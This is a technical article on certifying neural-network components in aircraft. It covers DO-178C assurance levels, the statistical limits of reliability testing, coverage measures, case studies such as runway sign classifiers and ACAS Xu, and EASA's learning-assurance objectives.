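Engineers first assign a level to a function of the aircraft. Under ARP4754B, the current edition of the aircraft development guideline, they then allocate levels to the hardware and software that implement the function, as LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing v2.1* explains. The design affects which level each part receives.

Suppose a neural network steers an aircraft towards the runway, and acting on a wrong output near the ground would be catastrophic. If the network works alone, its software needs Level A. Engineers could add a monitor that compares the aircraft's position with a radio landing aid and disconnects the network if the two disagree. A wrong output would then lead to a second approach, which adds to the crew's work. A crash would require both a wrong output and a failed monitor on the same approach. The engineers can therefore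 argue for a lower level for the network, while the monitor, which is much simpler to verify, keeps a high one. ARP4754 gives the rules for assigning these levels.

This works only if the two parts fail independently. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. A second network trained on the same images would be a poor monitor, because fog that causes errors in one may well cause errors in the other.

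### A level is not a failure rate

Besides a level, each failure condition has a limit on how often it may occur. For major conditions, the FAA gives an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions and 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) for catastrophic ones. The average covers the whole operating life of every aircraft of the type.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from the aim of having less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions (a round assumption) that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute a hundredth of 10⁻⁷, which is 10⁻⁹. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have ten times the intended accident rate.

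These limits suit hardware, because engineers can estimate how often a valve or sensor breaks from records of similar parts. They have no such records of how many mistakes a programmer leaves in a flight control program. The FAA calls these mistakes errors and distinguishes them from the failures they may cause. It accepts exhaustive testing as a way to find errors in simple systems. Such testing may be impossible for complex systems, so the applicant may use development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors. The rigour of this work depends on the severity of the failure.

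In 2016, Airbus objected to a proposed European rule because the rule seemed to treat assigning a level as a safety objective in its own right. EASA partially accepted the comment and replied that, for development errors, a safety objective such as "extremely improbable" is translated into a level of confidence in the development process. DO-178C's stated purpose, as quoted in an FAA report, also refers to a "level of confidence in safety" and gives no failure rate.

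Tables for engineers often blur the difference between software levels and failure rates. Rapita's original table prints a failure rate beside every level, with 10⁻⁹ next to Level A, so a reader could easily conclude that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The objectives don't support that conclusion. The limit on the corresponding failure conditions is 100 times stricter for Level A than for Level B, but Level A adds two objectives and twelve requirements for independence, and nobody has shown that this additional work makes software 100 times more reliable.

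### What a test without failures shows

Testing is the obvious way to measure a failure rate. Suppose a program has the same unknown probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all *n* trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5%, a run of *n* passes would be surprising, so a tester can reject that value of *p*. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper bound:

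p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about one in a thousand. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The same calculation works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate:

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for one unit running continuously |
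|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A company could demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour by running 30 units for a little over a year. Demonstrating 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 1,000 years even with a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, and passengers would be exposed to any failures during the test.

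### The original argument

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in the early 1990s in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and calculated the expected time to the first failure. It was 1.14 million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000 units in parallel. A good estimate needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take longer.

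They then considered reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how quickly it improved as developers removed bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the failure rate they needed. Developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second. For the other five programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates optimistically assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

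Running several separately written programs and voting on their outputs does not solve the problem either. The calculated reliability is high only if the versions fail independently, and confirming independence by testing at such low failure rates would also take too long.

They found an exception. A system that receives one input a day in normal operation, but that testers can feed ten inputs a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. A flight control system already receives ten or more inputs a second in normal operation, so it cannot benefit from faster testing.

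Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after considering redundancy and good engineering practice as well as testing. Combining several kinds of evidence supported stronger claims, but these often still fell short by several orders of magnitude. They proposed that society should accept less confidence in such systems, set less strict requirements at first, or not deploy them. They summarised DO-178B by saying that regulators required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some readers called this summary a caricature.

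### Later replies and the use of prior evidence

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these papers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe practitioners who think that assigning probabilities to design faults wastes resources and invites self-delusion. Others cite the impossibility of demonstrating 10⁻⁹ as proof that DO-178B was right not to require it. That second inference is weak, because one kind of evidence is not sufficient just because another cannot be obtained.

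Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that their earlier paper, contrary to a common reading, set no fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and it changes over time. Faster computers now make very long simulated tests feasible, but other doubts then become more important, such as whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong is correct. Requirements have also become stricter, from a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand for the protection system of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B to 10⁻⁹ for that of a later proposed reactor.

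Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case. He argues that measurement is unlikely to be practical in every case, so standards will probably never require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, does highly recommend probabilistic testing at its top integrity level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

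The 3/n bound does not take into account what was known about a program before the test. One way to include that knowledge is to estimate the probability that the program is perfect, meaning that it contains no fault that could cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini argue that reviews and proofs are evidence of perfection rather than of a particular low failure rate, because their purpose is to remove or exclude faults.

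A calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a program has run for *n* hours without a failure. If the testers began with no opinion about its failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible, the chance that it survives another *n* hours is only 50%. Now suppose that they began with probability θ that it was perfect. Let *s* be the chance that an imperfect version would survive *n* hours. The chance of a failure in the next *n* hours is then

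(1 − θ) × s × (1 − s) / (θ + (1 − θ) × s)

With θ at 90%, the chance of failure is at most 2.6% for any value of *s*, so the same test now supports a chance of surviving of at least 97%, up from 50%.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from the 90%, which needs justification. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry does not collect the necessary evidence, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Without such records, the value of θ rests largely on expert opinion.

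The probability that a component is perfect is also useful for systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. The system can fail only if channel A fails and channel B is imperfect. If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, multiplying the two gives a system failure probability of at most one in a million per demand. Multiplying is easier to defend here than for two failure rates, because whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next. But the same engineers may have misjudged both numbers for the same reason. This approach suits systems that pair a complicated component, which is certainly imperfect, with a simple monitor that might be perfect.

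### Error rates measured in percent

Developers usually report an image network's accuracy as a percentage. A network that gets 1% of images wrong and processes ten a second makes about 360 errors an hour. If every error were catastrophic, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per image, roughly twelve orders of magnitude below the network's 1% error rate.

More testing does not close that gap. If a network makes 100 errors on 10,000 independent images, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1.2%. Testing on a million images would bring the bound closer to the true rate, but that rate would still be about 1%. The rest of the system therefore has to keep most errors from becoming dangerous.

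A common idea is to act only when several successive frames agree, but errors in successive frames are not independent. Low sun that hides the runway in one frame will still be there a tenth of a second later. If each frame has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of five wrong frames in a row could therefore be close to 1%. It would be 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion, only if the errors were independent.

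The same dependence can inflate the test count. Supporting the runway detector's limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. Suppose a team films 50 approaches, each 60 seconds long at ten frames a second, and the detector gets all 30,000 frames right. Because the limit is per approach, this result supports a limit of only 3/50, or 6%, rather than the 10⁻⁴ obtained by dividing 3 by 30,000. Even 50 may be too high a count if the aircraft flew all the approaches to one runway on one clear afternoon, because the test would then cover only one kind of weather.

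The trials also have to be representative, with each condition occurring as often in testing as it will in service. Suppose the team does complete 30,000 independent approaches, none of them in snow. In service, 1% of approaches are in snow, and the detector fails on a tenth of those. Its overall failure rate is then one in a thousand, ten times the limit, although it passed every test. The 3/n bound was correct only for approaches without snow.

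Testing each condition separately avoids this but multiplies the work. The runway sign classifier's operating conditions had 1,296 combinations. It would take about 3.9 million independent images without an error to bound the failure rate at one in a thousand for each combination, and the result would still not cover a condition missing from the list. If an error occurs and the developers retrain the network, the new weights make it a different function, so strictly the count starts again from zero.

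### Grading rigour for machine learning

AMLAS does not define levels of rigour. A developer goes through the same six stages for a satellite that detects wildfires as for a car's emergency brakes, and the amount of evidence depends on the safety requirement and on what reviewers find convincing. This avoids the implication that completing a fixed list of tasks gives a known amount of confidence. However, a small company has little idea how much work will be enough, and two reviewers can disagree about it.

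ISO/IEC 15026-3 offers some support for the approach in AMLAS. It restricts integrity levels to areas with substantial experience and says that assurance cases matter more where experience is thinner or less well understood. Aviation has decades of experience with conventional software but very little with neural networks in flight, so any new scale of levels for neural networks would at first rest mostly on judgement.

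Others have tried to fit machine learning into the existing levels. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network trained before the flight and not changed afterwards can meet every Level D objective, given certain assumptions about how the developers work. In *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) aim for Level C by combining a protective system architecture with verification methods designed for machine learning. Level C corresponds to major failure conditions, whose limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour could still be verified by a large test programme, but the limits for Levels A and B are too low to verify this way.

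## Which DO-178C objectives a machine-learning component cannot meet

In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint working group on machine learning in aviation. Its statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), assesses whether current software, hardware and system standards are compatible with machine learning, and outlines what a new standard would need. Dmitriev and colleagues note that it gives little detail on specific objectives, so they went through DO-178C objective by objective. A trained network can still meet most of them, but engineers rely on the few it cannot meet to find unintended behaviour.

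### The refinement chain for a trained network

People normally write low-level requirements between the high-level requirements and the code, but for a neural network, a training algorithm replaces this step.

Dmitriev and colleagues place training at the system level, before the software process begins. The developers write textual requirements for the network, such as a minimum detection rate, and treat these as the high-level requirements. The trained network, with its weights fixed, counts as the low-level requirements, because a programmer can write code directly from its arithmetic. The idea comes from an example in DO-331, in which system engineers hand a finished design model to the software team. The team may still have to write a few low-level requirements in words, such as those for the library that multiplies matrices.

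Researchers disagree about where the training data belong in this chain. In their later studies, Dmitriev and colleagues count the data among the high-level requirements, while Luettig and colleagues treat them as the low-level requirements. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* instead treats the learned algorithm as the low-level requirements, and its one explicit low-level requirement specifies which variations the training data must include.

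None of these choices fits well. A training image is not a requirement in the DO-178C sense. Developers are usually pleased with a network that gives the right answer for 99% of its training images, but code that satisfies only 99% of its requirements does not comply with the standard.

### Objectives that survive

On Dmitriev and colleagues' reading, the objectives fall into three groups:

| Result | Objectives | Reason |
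|---|---|---|
| They carry over | Planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison; checks on source code; compatibility with the target computer | They concern records, ordinary code or hardware |
| Engineers can reinterpret them | Developing low-level requirements; checking that these are accurate, consistent and comply with the high-level requirements | The network stands in for the requirements, and tests replace reviews |
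| They lose their purpose | Identifying derived low-level requirements; tracing low-level requirements upwards; covering them with tests; structural coverage | Nobody can divide the weights into parts with separate purposes |

Twenty-one of the 71 objectives are administrative. A set of images needs version control, like source code, but the usual tools handle thousands of image files poorly. For their sign classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues added a tool that stores the images on a separate server and keeps text references to them under version control. The code that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so reviewers can check it for overflow, memory use and running time. Engineers can also run the same inputs through the original network and the code on the target computer and compare the outputs.

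Reinterpretation has a drawback, because tests on images must replace a review. DO-331 already accepts simulation of a design model as evidence, provided that engineers also verify the simulation cases. But in the landing warning, one engineer could review low-level requirement L1 against its parent while another tested the finished code, and the review might catch a mistake that the tests missed. For the sign classifier, five design objectives and two executable-code objectives all rest on the same tests of the networks, so a poor choice of test images would weaken the evidence for all seven.

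### Objectives that lose their purpose

A reviewer can trace the 4,000 in L1 to the 500 feet in its parent requirement, but cannot trace an individual weight in a sign detector this way, because each weight affects the detector's output for many signs in many kinds of weather.

This also prevents the software team from following the rule on derived requirements. Suppose the training images happen to show most holding-position signs beside yellow grass, and the network partly relies on the grass to recognise them. No high-level requirement mentions grass, so the team should report this behaviour to the safety engineers as a derived requirement, but they cannot because they do not know about it.

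Storing the weights separately from the code makes compliance harder. DO-178C allows a program's behaviour to be changed by a separate file of parameter data, but developers must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, even at Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that verification impossible for a large network and assume that developers will not use such a file. Two identical networks could therefore have different chances of approval if their developers stored the weights differently.

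Structural coverage, by contrast, is too easy to achieve. An applicant could meet the coverage objectives with one test and learn almost nothing about the network. The code for a layer is typically a loop that, for each neuron, multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. One image sends data through every neuron, and some of the sums will normally be positive and others negative, so that image executes every statement and takes both branches. It also achieves MC/DC, the strictest of the three coverage measures, because the decision contains only one condition. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage.

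In the landing warning, coverage analysis revealed a forgotten line that silenced the sound, because no test had executed it. It can't reveal the sign detector's reliance on yellow grass this way, because that reliance depends on the same weights that recognise signs correctly, and every test uses those weights. The engineers will notice the problem only if they test an image of a sign without yellow grass, and the coverage figures don't show that such a test is missing.

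*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) offers a different reason for the failure: DO-178C assumes deterministic behaviour, which neural networks lack. But a network with fixed weights is deterministic, giving the same output for the same image as long as the hardware does the arithmetic in the same way. The paper also quotes an EASA report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". This is a better objection, because even a perfectly repeatable test result does not tell engineers what the network will do with a new image.

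### Neuron coverage

In 2017, the developers of the testing tool DeepXplore proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. A neuron that no test has activated was meant to be like a line of code that no test has executed. According to *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), researchers believed that inputs that covered a network's logic would be effective at revealing its defects.

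Many variants followed. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes others that count combinations of neurons within a layer, clusters of outputs or paths through several layers. Sign-sign coverage, which adapts MC/DC to networks, takes a lot of computation. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula in which the number of steps grows with the square of the number of neurons and with the number of pairs of tests. For 1,000 tests on a network with a million neurons, it gives about 10¹⁸ steps.

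Activating every neuron at least once during testing is easy to achieve, but it is a weak test. In a network of 300 neurons, a handful of varied inputs might be enough. But the neurons can be on or off in up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, and each combination can make the network calculate a different function of its inputs, so those few inputs test a negligible share of the combinations.

Experiments have also cast doubt on the value of neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test sets with higher neuron coverage and found that they detected fewer defects, contained less natural images and favoured certain output classes. Luettig and colleagues conclude from such studies that covering neurons does not cover behaviour in the way that covering lines of code does. This is plausible because individual neurons are not designed for a purpose, while each line of code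 should serve a requirement.

Researchers are still proposing and disputing measures of this kind. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews a newer measure that considers whole layers and the distribution of their outputs. Dmitriev and colleagues listed neuron coverage as a possible remedy in their second study, but concluded in their third that no relevant measure existed for their networks.

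### Level D: the analysis and the first sign classifier

The first study by Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a network can meet every Level D objective. This follows almost directly from how they set up the chain. They count the network as low-level requirements, and Level D has no objectives for those, so the problems with traceability and coverage never arise. The remaining work is to write requirements in words, test against them and keep proper records. They reached the same conclusion for hardware under DO-254 and for ARP4754A, whose objectives treat each component as a black box.

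Researchers have argued that a network can comply at Level D because Level D requires little scrutiny of any software's internals. This limited scrutiny is reasonable when a failure means slightly more work for the crew. But according to the group's later talk, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, no authority had yet recognised a means of compliance for machine learning, even at low criticality.

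To try out the process, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, designed a system that recognises airport signs while an aircraft taxis. They considered three uses for the same network:

| Use | Level |
|---|---|
| Read signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them | D |
| Warn the pilot at a sign such as "do not enter", then brake if there is no reaction | C |
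| Guide an autonomous aircraft | B or A |

The first version uses a standard object detector called YOLOv2, which takes an image of 128 by 128 pixels and returns the type and position of each sign. Its precision had to exceed 95%. A flight simulator produced about 1,000 images. The developers kept 500 of them, from four airports, and used 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. They added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. On the combined real and simulated test images, the network scored above 99%.

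The developers calculated the score by dividing the number of correct detections by the number of signs in the images. Most engineers call this recall, and false detections do not lower it. In the robustness tests, which used poor light and objects that only resembled signs, the network passed whenever it reported nothing, even if a sign was present. A detector that never reported anything would have failed the normal tests but passed all of the robustness tests.

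The sample was also small. Even with no errors, 50 independent real images can only support an error rate below about 6%, and the requirement allowed at most 5%. When the network failed on test images, the developers corrected the data, enlarged the set from 100 to 500 images and tested again until it passed. Repeated testing like this tends to inflate the final score. Dmitriev and colleagues said they wanted to demonstrate a concept and had not attempted full testing on real images.

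The study listed 11 development and verification objectives for Level D. To meet them, the researchers reviewed the written requirements and the training images, and sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements the images covered. The study did not cover three of the objectives: the software architecture, loading the code onto the target computer, and checking that it works there. Ordinary methods should be enough for these, but nobody showed this for the classifier.

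### Level C: two networks and a monitor

Unlike Level D, Level C has objectives for low-level requirements, so the gaps have to be addressed. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev and colleagues do this by changing the architecture. They keep YOLOv2 and add a second detector, Faster R-CNN, which first looks for likely sign positions and then classifies them. Different people developed the two networks, using different programming languages and images from different flight simulators. An ordinary program, the safety monitor, compares the networks' outputs and marks the result as invalid if they disagree about the type of sign or if the positions they give for it are too far apart. Each network then needs only Level D, while the system as a whole keeps Level C.

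The monitor measures agreement about position by dividing the area the two predicted boxes share by the total area they cover. It accepts any value of at least 0.32, so two boxes of equal size offset sideways by half their width, which score 0.33, count as agreeing. The developers chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. They did not base it on how large an error would be dangerous.

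(The reported statistics contain a slip. Dmitriev and colleagues give the agreement values a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1. The curve they fitted implies about 0.15.)

They analysed 23 objectives from DO-178C and DO-331, leaving out those that already apply at Level D and those for source code and administration. By their count, they met 14 directly, covered four about executable code by testing the networks instead, and justified five through the architecture. Their own table ties only four to the architecture:

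- identifying derived low-level requirements
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- covering low-level requirements with tests
- achieving statement coverage.

The fifth appears to be coverage of the data and control that pass between components. According to the paper's table, ordinary methods could satisfy this objective, but the study did not include it. At higher levels, decision coverage and MC/DC would join the four objectives that lose their purpose, making six out of 71.

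A tool helps with one part of traceability by linking each image to the written conditions it represents, such as snow or a camera height of 1.0 to 1.3 metres. A chart shows how many images cover each condition, so a reviewer can spot any condition with too few. However, nobody can follow these links beyond the data into the weights.

The architecture does not meet the four objectives, but it gives a reason to do without them. That reason is convincing only if the two networks seldom make the same mistake. Checking this would require a count of the images on which both networks fail, but the developers report only how closely the boxes agree.

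There is reason to expect the two networks to share failures, because both learned from simulated images and both data sets follow the same list of airports, weather and times of day. Any condition missing from that list is therefore missing from both data sets. If both networks overlook a sign, the monitor detects no disagreement, and the aircraft could cross a holding position without warning. Luettig and colleagues also doubt that the usual rules for combining lower-level components apply here, because nobody has shown that networks remain independent or that a monitor can reliably tell when one is performing badly.

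The same doubt applies at Level A. The hypothetical system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* has three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. The network chosen for the study had four to six times as much test error at night as in other conditions. If all three cameras used this network, their results would tend to get worse together at night and might still agree.

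### ACAS Xu, a favourable case

A machine-learning component may be able to satisfy DO-178C when it replaces something that already has an exact specification, such as the lookup tables in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu uses the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft to choose one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the best choices beforehand and stored them in the tables, which take up several gigabytes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

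Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate the tables. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers. The tables give engineers the right answer for every situation, whereas the right answers for the sign classifier are known only for images that somebody has labelled.

The networks are also small enough for formal verification. A tool called Reluplex searches a range of inputs for a counterexample to a required property, such as that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The tool splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are on and which are off, and rules out many cases together. Within each case, the network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. If no case contains a counterexample, the property holds for every input in the range, which testing could not establish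 because there are infinitely many inputs.

The original study had ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives the 186 checks that engineers now use as a standard set. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. When a property may fail for a few inputs, it is useful to know how likely a violation is. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates lower and upper limits on that probability for an ACAS Xu network.

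However, ten properties are far from a full specification. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. Not every difference is dangerous, since a strong left turn may work as well as a weak one. But agreement was worst in the situations that need a turn, which are the ones the system was built for. A single average would have hidden this, because most situations need no turn.

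### Correcting the network with a table

Engineers can also use the tables to correct the network's errors, by comparing the two at every entry and storing the entries the network gets wrong. In flight, the system first checks this list of exceptions and uses the network only if the situation is not on it. Christensen and colleagues call the combination a Safety Net and tested it on simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. Their best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries. With the exceptions included, these networks took up almost 1,000 times less space than the original table for the horizontal system and more than 10 times less for the vertical one.

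This fits the logic of DO-178C well. The table is the requirement, and the developers have checked the combined system against all of it. They do not need to know what any weight is for, because the system gives the right output for every entry. A full table also comes close to the complete set of requirements needed under DO-333 when proofs replace tests.

The guarantee applies only to the points in the table, not to the situations between them. An earlier version also covered the regions between points, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft already at the same height. The full ACAS X systems have up to 10,000 times as many situations as the simplified ones.

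A more basic objection to using a network here is that the complete table, which makes the network unusually easy to verify, also lets engineers do without one. Boniol and colleagues compressed the same tables with binary decision diagrams, which merge identical chains of yes-or-no questions. The diagrams give exactly the advisory in the table for each of nearly 90 million situations per table, so there is no list of exceptions to maintain.

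### Why the result does not extend to vision

Size is part of the problem. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, while a network that takes a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152. Checking a property of a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. That figure is a rough guide, since the tools are improving and some properties are much easier to check than others.

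Developers can also reduce a network's input so that a verification tool can handle the network. The runway alignment network receives images cropped, converted to greyscale and reduced to 8 by 16 pixels for this reason. A tool could then prove, for instance, that a small change in brightness never moves the estimated centre line by more than a metre, but not that the estimate is right, because no table gives the correct position for every pattern of 128 brightness values.

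One benchmark in the 2025 competition tries to avoid this problem for handwritten digits. It joins a classifier to a second network that generates altered versions of a given image, and the verification tool has to prove that the classifier recognises all of them. The proof covers only alterations that the second network can produce, and someone has to judge whether these resemble what a camera would record.

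A faster tool would not remove this difficulty, because verifying a sign detector as fully as a Safety Net would require a rule that gives the right answer for every possible image. Engineers train a network because nobody can write that rule down.

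## The objectives that aviation bodies have written for machine learning

Nobody can write a rule that gives the right answer for every image, so aviation bodies have instead written objectives for the data, the training and the behaviour of the finished model, all of which developers can check. None of these objectives yet has the standing of DO-178C. EASA's objectives are guidance that it plans to turn into rules, the joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE International is still a draft, and the FAA has so far settled its requirements project by project.

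### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA developed much of its approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes two joint studies. The first, from July 2019 to March 2020, used a network that guides a landing from camera images. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a network that detects other aircraft. About half of the report's authors worked for Daedalean, which had a commercial interest in objectives that its products could meet.

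The first study produced a W-shaped development process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. Machine learning adds a second V. Developers work down from the requirements to training and up to a check of the trained model, then down again to put the model on the aircraft's hardware and up through the final checks.

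| Step | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Requirements management | Write requirements for the ML component, using ordinary system development methods |
| Data management | Collect, label and process the data |
| Learning process management | Choose the performance measures, the candidate models and the way to select among them |
| Model training | Train and compare models until one performs best |
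| Learning process verification | Test that one model on held-out data and study its failures |
| Model implementation | Convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware |
| Inference model verification and integration | Check accuracy, running time and memory use on that hardware |
| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements |
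| Requirements verification | Check the component, then the system, against the original requirements |

"Inference" here means running a trained model on new inputs, not a reasoning step in an assurance case.

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 defines learning assurance as planned work that gives adequate confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", so that the trained component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalises to new inputs and withstands disturbances. Identifying and correcting errors resembles DO-178C's approach to programming errors, but the conditions on the trained component are new, because DO-178C has no objective for how well software handles inputs unlike those in the tests.

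Besides learning assurance, EASA wants an analysis of safety, security and ethics, and evidence that people can work with the system. Further objectives deal with the risk that remains when developers cannot explain a model well enough to meet the other objectives.

### A runway requirement under EASA's objectives

In an invented example, a system must show the crew where the runway is during the last 2 kilometres of the approach, in daylight, when visibility is at least 3 kilometres. The safety engineers rate a wrong position as a major failure condition, which makes the software Level C, and allow the network to miss the runway on at most one approach in 1,000.

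The developers first have to define the conditions, and EASA requires them to do this with an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain for the ML component. Visibility of 3 kilometres belongs in the operational domain, because the airport reports it to the crew. The network receives only images, so the developers have to translate that figure into things that change an image, such as haze, the angle of the sun, water on the lens and snow on the markings. An assessor would expect a list of these parameters with their ranges, and a reason why the list matches the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, reports that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a framework for doing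 so.

The system also needs to detect when it has left the domain. If fog cuts visibility to 1 kilometre during the approach, the network will still produce an output. According to Cima and colleagues, any performance guarantee on new data requires a check that the inputs fit the expected distribution.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) summarises several of EASA's numbered objectives. Under DM-07 and DM-08, the developers define quality requirements for the data, covering "completeness, accuracy, labeling correctness and more", and verify the data against them. For the runway detector, the evidence would include the number of approaches in each range of visibility and an audit of the labels. If haze hides the far end of the runway from the annotators, they will mark it inaccurately in the images that are hardest for the network.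 The developers might have to calculate the runway's edges from the aircraft's recorded position instead. AMLAS has comparable criteria for data.

Objective LM-03 requires developers to identify the hardware and software they use for training. They must qualify this environment only if they want credit for it, that is, if they ask the authority to trust the model because a reliable tool produced it. The preferred approach is to rely on the environment as little as possible and verify the finished model. DO-330 follows similar reasoning for software tools.

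Objectives LM-02 and LM-05 require suitable performance measures and a test on independent data. Developers must not use the test data to choose among models. Cima and colleagues correct a misleading phrase on this point in the first study's report and warn that testing several models on the same test set can invalidate the guarantees. The first runway sign classifier had this problem because its developers retested it until it passed.

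An average is also too weak here. Suppose 3% of the test approaches have visibility between 3 and 4 kilometres. A network that missed the runway on 2% of those approaches and on no others would miss it on 0.06% of all approaches, which is within the overall limit of one in 1,000. But it would exceed that limit by a factor of 20 in the worst permitted weather. For that visibility range alone, the team would need about 3,000 independent approaches without a miss to support the limit. Such weather is uncommon, so the team will be tempted to simulate it, and would then have to show that simulated haze affects the network as real haze does.

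### What a generalisation bound can show

Objective LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which are limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on the examples already seen. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives one for a finished model tested on *n* independent examples that it never saw in training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ error in the test + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

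For 10,000 test images and δ of 5%, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. If the network gets 2% of the test images wrong, its error rate on new images from the same distribution is therefore at most 3.2%, with 95% confidence. (For a network with very few test errors, other formulas give a tighter limit, such as the 3/n bound for none.)

A bound based on the training images is much weaker, because training selected the network for doing well on them. The bound then has to allow for every function that training could have produced. If there are *N* such functions, the margin becomes

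√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with one million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2 to the power of 32 million functions. The margin is then uninformative, because it stays above 100% until the developers have more than 11 million training images. Researchers have found tighter bounds, but for large networks a held-out test is usually easier to defend.

Like the 3/n bound, both formulas assume that the examples are representative of the inputs in service, so they depend on the operational design domain and the data objectives.

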